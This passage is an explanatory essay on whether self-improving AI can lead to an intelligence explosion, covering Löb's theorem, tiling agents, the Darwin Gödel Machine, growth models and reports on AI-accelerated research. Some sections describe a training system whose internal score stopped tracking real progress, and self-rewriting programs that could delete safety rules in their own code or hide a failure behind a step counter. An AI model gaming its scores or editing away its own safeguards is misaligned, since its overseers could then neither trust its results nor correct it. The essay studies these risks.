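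A more common obstacle is that nobody can write down the relevant facts as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding program that gains a tool for running tests. The tool might help or cause confusion, depending on how the program's language model was trained. No one knows how to derive the answer, but trying the tool is an easy way to find out.

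Schmidhuber says these limits shouldn't worry us, because if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". But he underrates testing, since engineers routinely adopt improvements based on tests rather than proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Even with unlimited time, a program that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let X be any statement. If S proves the statement "if S proves X, then X is true", then S also proves X itself. So S can prove that a proof of X in S would guarantee X's truth only if S already proves X.

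The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves X, then X is true".
2. Add the axiom "X is false" to S, and call the result T. T can prove that S doesn't prove X, since otherwise X would be true.
3. If S doesn't prove X, then adding "X is false" to S creates no contradiction. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system does that. So "X is false" contradicts S, which means that S proves X.

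Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving in S that doing so is safe. It could hand control to a faster program that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the point of a faster successor is to find plans the original hasn't found. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs. But to conclude that those actions will be safe, it must also prove that whatever S proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for a given action only if it already proves that action safe. So the program can't approve the successor, although a person who trusts S would see nothing wrong with it.

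The difficulty arises only for proofs that the original program hasn't checked. If the successor submitted each proof before acting, the original could check it and accept the conclusion, but the original would then have to approve every action. A Gödel machine may face the same difficulty, because the value of a rewrite can depend on later rewrites that the machine will base on proofs it hasn't yet found.

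### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 draft and called it the "Löbian obstacle". They studied "tiling" agents, which build successors that reason the same way they do, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They and others have found several partial solutions.

The simplest approach is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. A program that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, but the chain ends after ten generations. Starting a trillion levels up would provide enough generations for most purposes, but no program in the chain could approve a successor whose axioms were as strong as its own.

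Benja Fallenstein proposed a way for a program to approve a successor with the same axioms. The axioms include a symbol for an unspecified number, and the program counts the successor's guarantees as holding for a number one lower. This lets the program approve the successor, but its own guarantees then depend on this number instead of being unlimited.

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and three co-authors, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, showed that a system can have beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any margin, as long as it doesn't claim perfect accuracy. They proved that such beliefs exist but gave no practical way to compute them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that gradually comes to trust its own future beliefs.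 It is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Too much trust in successors can also cause trouble. Suppose a program has to press a button eventually, but may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that some later version will press it. If every version can prove this about the versions after it, none of them ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

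These difficulties arise for programs that require proof. People routinely trust colleagues, and their own future judgement, on evidence weaker than proof, and a program could do the same.

### Knowing when learning is complete

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that self-rewriting can't take a system beyond the problems that are computable from the resources it already has. These resources include every source of answers the system can consult, such as a database or a teacher. A fixed program with the same resources can simulate every rewrite, including changes to the part that does the rewriting, so it can solve whatever the changing system solves. If the resources are computable, no series of rewrites will produce a program that solves the halting problem.

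Lu also asks when a learner can stop consulting its teacher and still be sure of answering every future question correctly. In a small example, the teacher has a secret rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. The learner knows that the rule looks at only the last three binary digits of the number. It picks out some of those digits and gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. There are eight such rules, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6:

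| Number | Last three binary digits | Rule A: uses the last two digits | Rule B: uses only the first of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

Three different questions haven't identified the rule, because rules A and B give the same answers to all of them. The learner could have predicted the answer for 6 from the answers for 3 and 5, because under all eight rules it is 1 exactly when those two differ. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, each answer halves the number of possible rules, from eight to four to two to one. The learner can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

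The learner can be certain only because it started with the information that just three digits mattered. Lu calls this kind of information a completion specification, and proves that no general procedure can extract it from arbitrary programs. The proof uses a feature that equals 1 for the number n if a chosen program halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The feature is always 0 if the program never halts, so there is nothing to learn, but if the program does halt, the learner needs the answer to at least one question. A procedure that could always tell these two cases apart would solve the halting problem.

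Lu states that these results don't limit practical improvement. A system could keep storing answers it once worked out slowly, and so answer more and more questions instantly, without ever solving a problem that was previously uncomputable for it. The theorems also don't imply that future gains will be small or that every improvement needs human guidance. It is still possible to prove a completion specification in particular cases, as the three-digit example shows.

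Lu's simulations suggest how much such knowledge helps. The rules used 8, 12 or 16 features, some of which rarely affected the answers. Learners that dismissed the teacher once their predictions stopped changing had final error rates above 2% in 32% of 600 trials. Learners that first had to pass a test on fresh questions never exceeded 2%, but they needed about 1,033 answers on average and still kept the teacher in 12% of trials. Learners that knew the relevant features and chose their questions accordingly needed 12 answers on average and made no errors. Lu notes that a better statistical method might need far fewer than 1,033 answers.

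### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that have high scores and few offspring. Every agent has some chance.
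2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agents had gained better editing tools and new habits, such as making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues tested them on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages:

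| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, selected tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks that guided the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

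The last three rows are good evidence that the improvements weren't just tricks for passing one test with one model. But the gain on Polyglot fell from 24 points on the 50 tasks to 16.5 on the full set. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate progress. If 80 equally good agents each had a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the best score among them would average about 46%.

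Progress slowed sooner when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. Progress also slowed without the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants.

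This is still a narrow form of self-improvement, because the language model and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### A score that stopped working

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, went further and let AI agents retrain a language model with 30 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel. One reran the standard training method to measure how much results varied by chance, while the others tried changes to the data or the training. Another agent then used the results to write instructions for the next round. The system tracked an internal score and its place on the public leaderboard of a reasoning contest run by the chip company NVIDIA:

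| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly by training on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When they reduced the weight of those puzzles in training, the internal score for equations fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. The system then changed its instructions to distrust internal gains and look for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. It finished at 0.86, just below the top human entry's 0.87, and ranked 8th of about 4,000.

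Shi and colleagues describe this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. I think that is partly right, since the system identified which of its gains were misleading without human intervention during the run. But its instructions, which it couldn't edit, already defined the leaderboard as authoritative and the gap between the two scores as a warning sign. Nobody has repeated the run, and the final rise from 0.85 to 0.86 could be partly chance. The system also consulted the leaderboard after every round, so with enough rounds that score could become misleading too.

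### What tests can't guarantee

A common precaution is to use separate tasks for choosing changes and for measuring progress. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) accepts a change if the new version does at least as well as the current one on a set of validation tasks, and otherwise restores the current version. It then measures progress on other tasks, whose results never reach the part of the system that proposes changes. Its standard setup requires at least ten validation tasks. With only ten, a change that cut the true success rate from 60% to 50% would be accepted about 41% of the time.

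A successor can also score better on validation tasks but worse on others. In *SEAGym* (2026), two methods of self-improvement each gained 17.1 percentage points on validation tasks. On tasks of a different kind, one gained 6.3 points and the other lost 2.5. The better method's agent began by solving 34 of 80 training tasks, fell to 6 partway through, and ended at 43, but it could no longer solve four of the original 34.

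A higher score doesn't show what caused the improvement. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) therefore compares each agent with one that doesn't change, and checks whether removing what the agent has learned lowers its score.

More testing helps, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a successor passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million successes without a failure, and the conclusion would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

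Rice's theorem doesn't apply to what a program does within a time limit. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) therefore judge a rewrite only by its first T steps. They use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain its own full text. Their program simulates itself for T steps, scores the result and produces a modified version. This also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the method requires only approximate trust in the successor over those T steps.

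Testing a successor for T steps guarantees nothing about step T + 1. A successor with a built-in counter could behave perfectly for a million steps and fail on the next one. A test of two million steps would catch that failure, but it would miss a successor whose counter is set higher than two million.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that their kind of program can turn itself into any other program through a series of rewrites, so those rewrites might remove a safety rule in its own code. They conclude that such rules have to be kept where the program can't edit them. Most of the systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed already keep their standard of success where the system can't edit it.

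Proof is still useful for narrow changes. If a program replaces its sorting routine, it can rule out new sorting errors by proving that the new routine gives the same result as the old one for every list. It can then time both on typical lists to see whether the new one is faster. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this proof, because it is about one piece of code and not about everything a successor might later prove.

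## Do these limits rule out an intelligence explosion?

A system that tests its successors can keep improving without proving anything about them. For the improvements to become an intelligence explosion, each one has to make the next one larger or quicker to find. Several people have used simple equations to work out when that would happen.

### Naam's growth model

Naam argued that useful problems get disproportionately harder as they grow, and he applied this to designing minds. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

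The figure seems to come from a square root, since √2 is about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. But it conflicts with the rest of the example, in which the team has already built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. With the same time and equipment, that AI could at least repeat the team's work and build its own equal.

In a follow-up post, Naam used a more consistent model that a reader, Paul Baumbart, had put into a spreadsheet. It assumes that designers with intelligence 1 can create an AI with intelligence 2. If difficulty grows with the square, creating that AI takes 2² = 4 units of effort. An AI with twice the designers' ability can manage 8 units, so its successor has intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The same reasoning gives these results for other kinds of difficulty:

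| Difficulty of reaching intelligence N grows like | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |
| N² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |
| e^N | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

Successors keep improving in every row, but the gains shrink towards zero unless difficulty grows only in proportion to intelligence. Naam concludes that almost any other relationship between difficulty and intelligence prevents runaway improvement.

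Gwern replies that the model holds resources fixed, whereas a capable AI could obtain more computers and run many copies of itself. If the available computing doubles with each generation and the copies share the work perfectly, the AI with intelligence 2 in the N² row can manage 16 units of effort instead of 8. It then builds an AI with intelligence 4, which builds one with intelligence 8, so doubling the computing fully offsets the effect of the square. But the AI could then improve only as fast as someone could supply the computers, and copies rarely share work perfectly.

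### When growth runs away

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

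| r | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,470 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 42 years | Never |
| 1 | 20 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 11 years | After 15 years |
| 2 | 2 years | After 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is called a singularity, and it appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real system to reach it. The equation could still describe a long period of growth before something stops that growth.

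One way to estimate r is to let A be the efficiency of AI software. If an AI needs half as much computing, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. But researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Good ideas also become harder to find as A rises, an effect economists represent by a number β. This gives r = 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away if λ is larger than β. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

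### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation with A^r suggests that any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity, but this is true only because of the form of the equation. Ord replaces A^r with an arbitrary positive function f(A) and asks how long the climb takes. Getting through a small rise dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

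t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. It is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A, where it keeps growing like the logarithm of A.

The case f(A) = A log A lies in between. Its total grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of A, extremely slowly but without limit. If time is in years and k is 1, A grows from about 2.7 to a number with 100 digits in about 5.4 years, and the number of digits then increases tenfold every 2.3 years. A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks such growth is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. But any duplication of work could easily push growth below this narrow range.

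### The time each generation takes

Ord's more important point is that real feedback comes in steps. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in that period, however strong the feedback is. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

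In 1985 Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month, because someone has to manufacture the new chips. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month. The speed never becomes infinite, but it rises 4,096-fold every year from then on.

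The absence of a singularity isn't necessarily reassuring. Ord compares two extreme processes, both of which can start with A at 1. In the first, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This never leads to a singularity, but after four generations, or about two years, A has 620 digits. In the second, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after about a century, but after about two years A is only 3.1.

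Ord expects an explosion to go through phases. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential progress. As AI does more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, which finally flattens as capability approaches a ceiling. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions, take seconds, but Ord doubts they could go far while the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades.

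Some measures of an AI's ability can also become infinite while the ability itself remains limited. Suppose an AI makes 4 errors per 1,000 hours on a set of tasks one year, then 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the following years. Its average time between errors rises from 250 hours to 333, 500, 1,000 and finally infinity, but it has only stopped making errors on those tasks. Ord warns that the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could become infinite in a similar way. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a model could complete test tasks of any length while remaining worse than people at something else.

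### Limits with plenty of room

Growth can have a limit and still be enormous. Suppose the first generation doubles an AI's capability, and each later generation's gain, counted in doublings, is 0.7 times the previous one. The gains are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 doublings. The total growth is therefore about tenfold. It depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink:

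| Each gain as a share of the last | Total doublings | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 0.95 | 20 | About a million times |

The first row is Naam's model with square difficulty. Every row has a limit, so proving that a limit exists does little to show which row describes AI. Even tenfold growth could matter. Ord observes that if AI research ran ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would make a decade of progress each year.

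Similarly, a fixed ceiling a million times above the starting point is only about 20 doublings away. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, a system that has already improved 10,000-fold is at 1% of that ceiling, and its growth rate is still 99% of what it would be with no ceiling. Anyone measuring its growth up to then would have trouble detecting the ceiling.

An explosion could also stall below the highest possible level of intelligence, at the limit of what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Different explosions might therefore end at different levels.

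The physical caps in Jafari and colleagues' framework also limit the rate of improvement. A maximum rate rules out a singularity, because capability can then grow by only a finite amount in a finite time. Capability can still rise a long way if the maximum rate is high.

### The case for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion mostly assume the growth they need to demonstrate. He says sustained, accelerating growth is an unusual claim that needs strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. One is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips later took about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

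Thorstad is right about who has to provide the evidence, but his examples are weaker than they look. Chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 16% more researchers than the last. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, their number would grow much faster than needed, though they would still need factories and money, which have also become harder to provide. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially.

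François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against an intelligence explosion on different grounds in a 2017 essay. He wrote that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings, and that most human ability comes from civilisation rather than individual brains. He also argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries provide better research tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources.

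Yudkowsky replied that a mind needs to suit only the world that exists, which is highly structured. He also cited the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that better brains can matter enormously in the same world. Chollet's comparison with science is harder to dismiss, because science does feed back on itself and its progress hasn't exploded. But the brains doing the science have stayed much the same, whereas in an intelligence explosion the minds doing the research would improve.

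### Thinking without enough experiments

AI research needs both thinking and computing, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If a million AI researchers suddenly became available but the number of chips stayed the same, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace computing, which economists measure by the "elasticity of substitution", σ. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and thinking then rises to a million while computing stays the same. In the standard formula, research output rises by a factor of about 250,000 if σ is 2, 1,000 if σ is 1, and just under 2 if σ is 0.5.

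Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. They got two contradictory answers:

- If the input is the raw amount of computing, σ is about 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that the share of spending on wages fell. This suggests that thinking and computing can replace each other easily.
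- If the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ is about −0.10. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages as models grew, but the wage share still fell. This suggests that thinking is of little use without more experiments.

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the negative estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the first estimate, an explosion is possible without more hardware if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. On the second, an explosion would happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

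These estimates leave the question open. They are based on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also required assuming, from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. The second estimate might also be too pessimistic about what AI researchers could do if they were better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

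### Which brakes are theorems?

Theorems, physics, engineering and economics can all slow an intelligence explosion, but they do so in different ways:

| Brake | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Theorem | Some questions have to wait for experiments |
| No general test for improvement | Theorem | The system misses some good changes |
| NP-hardness | Theorem, if P ≠ NP | Exact answers to the hardest large cases stay out of reach |
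| Energy, heat and speed | Physics | Computing has a ceiling far above present hardware |
| Minimum generation time | Engineering | Growth stays finite |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Economics | Each gain costs more than the last |
| Duplicated work | Economics | Extra copies add less and less |
| Too few chips for experiments | Economics | Extra thinking adds little |

The economic constraints are the most likely to stop an explosion soon after it starts, and no theorem determines how strong they are. Computability and complexity theory don't imply that r is below 1 or that σ is close to zero. Estimating these values requires measuring how AI research is actually going.

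### The evidence so far

Naam returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress and superhuman ability in fields where computers can check the answers, but not a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

His evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without help, the company's models succeeded on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate for tasks of about three hours. Anthropic's chart showed AI leading or collaborating on more than 90% of research tasks but completing none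 alone. These records show that AI couldn't yet run a research programme. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because AI can speed up human researchers without replacing them.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached this threshold. Anthropic then let METR investigate for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

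The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI.

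These figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic, criticised this lack of detail or attributed the progress to spending on computing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know exactly how much.

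It is also unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in documents for its planned stock market listing that it might reach that threshold imminently. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company hadn't yet judged any current model to be over it.

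An intelligence explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising as the models improved. Even if the pace has doubled, that alone isn't enough, because a single new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought.

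The evidence on whether it will is mixed. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while progress only doubled. If both figures are right, a 12-fold increase in effective labour only doubles progress. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, so growth would run away only if β were smaller still. However, the staff may be overestimating their productivity, and the newest model's contribution may not have shown up in the scores yet.

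The blogger thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ord's analysis is a reason to distrust such extrapolations in either direction, because measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will run away. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, roughly one or two months apart. But companies can train several models at once, so these gaps don't show how long one model takes to help build the next.
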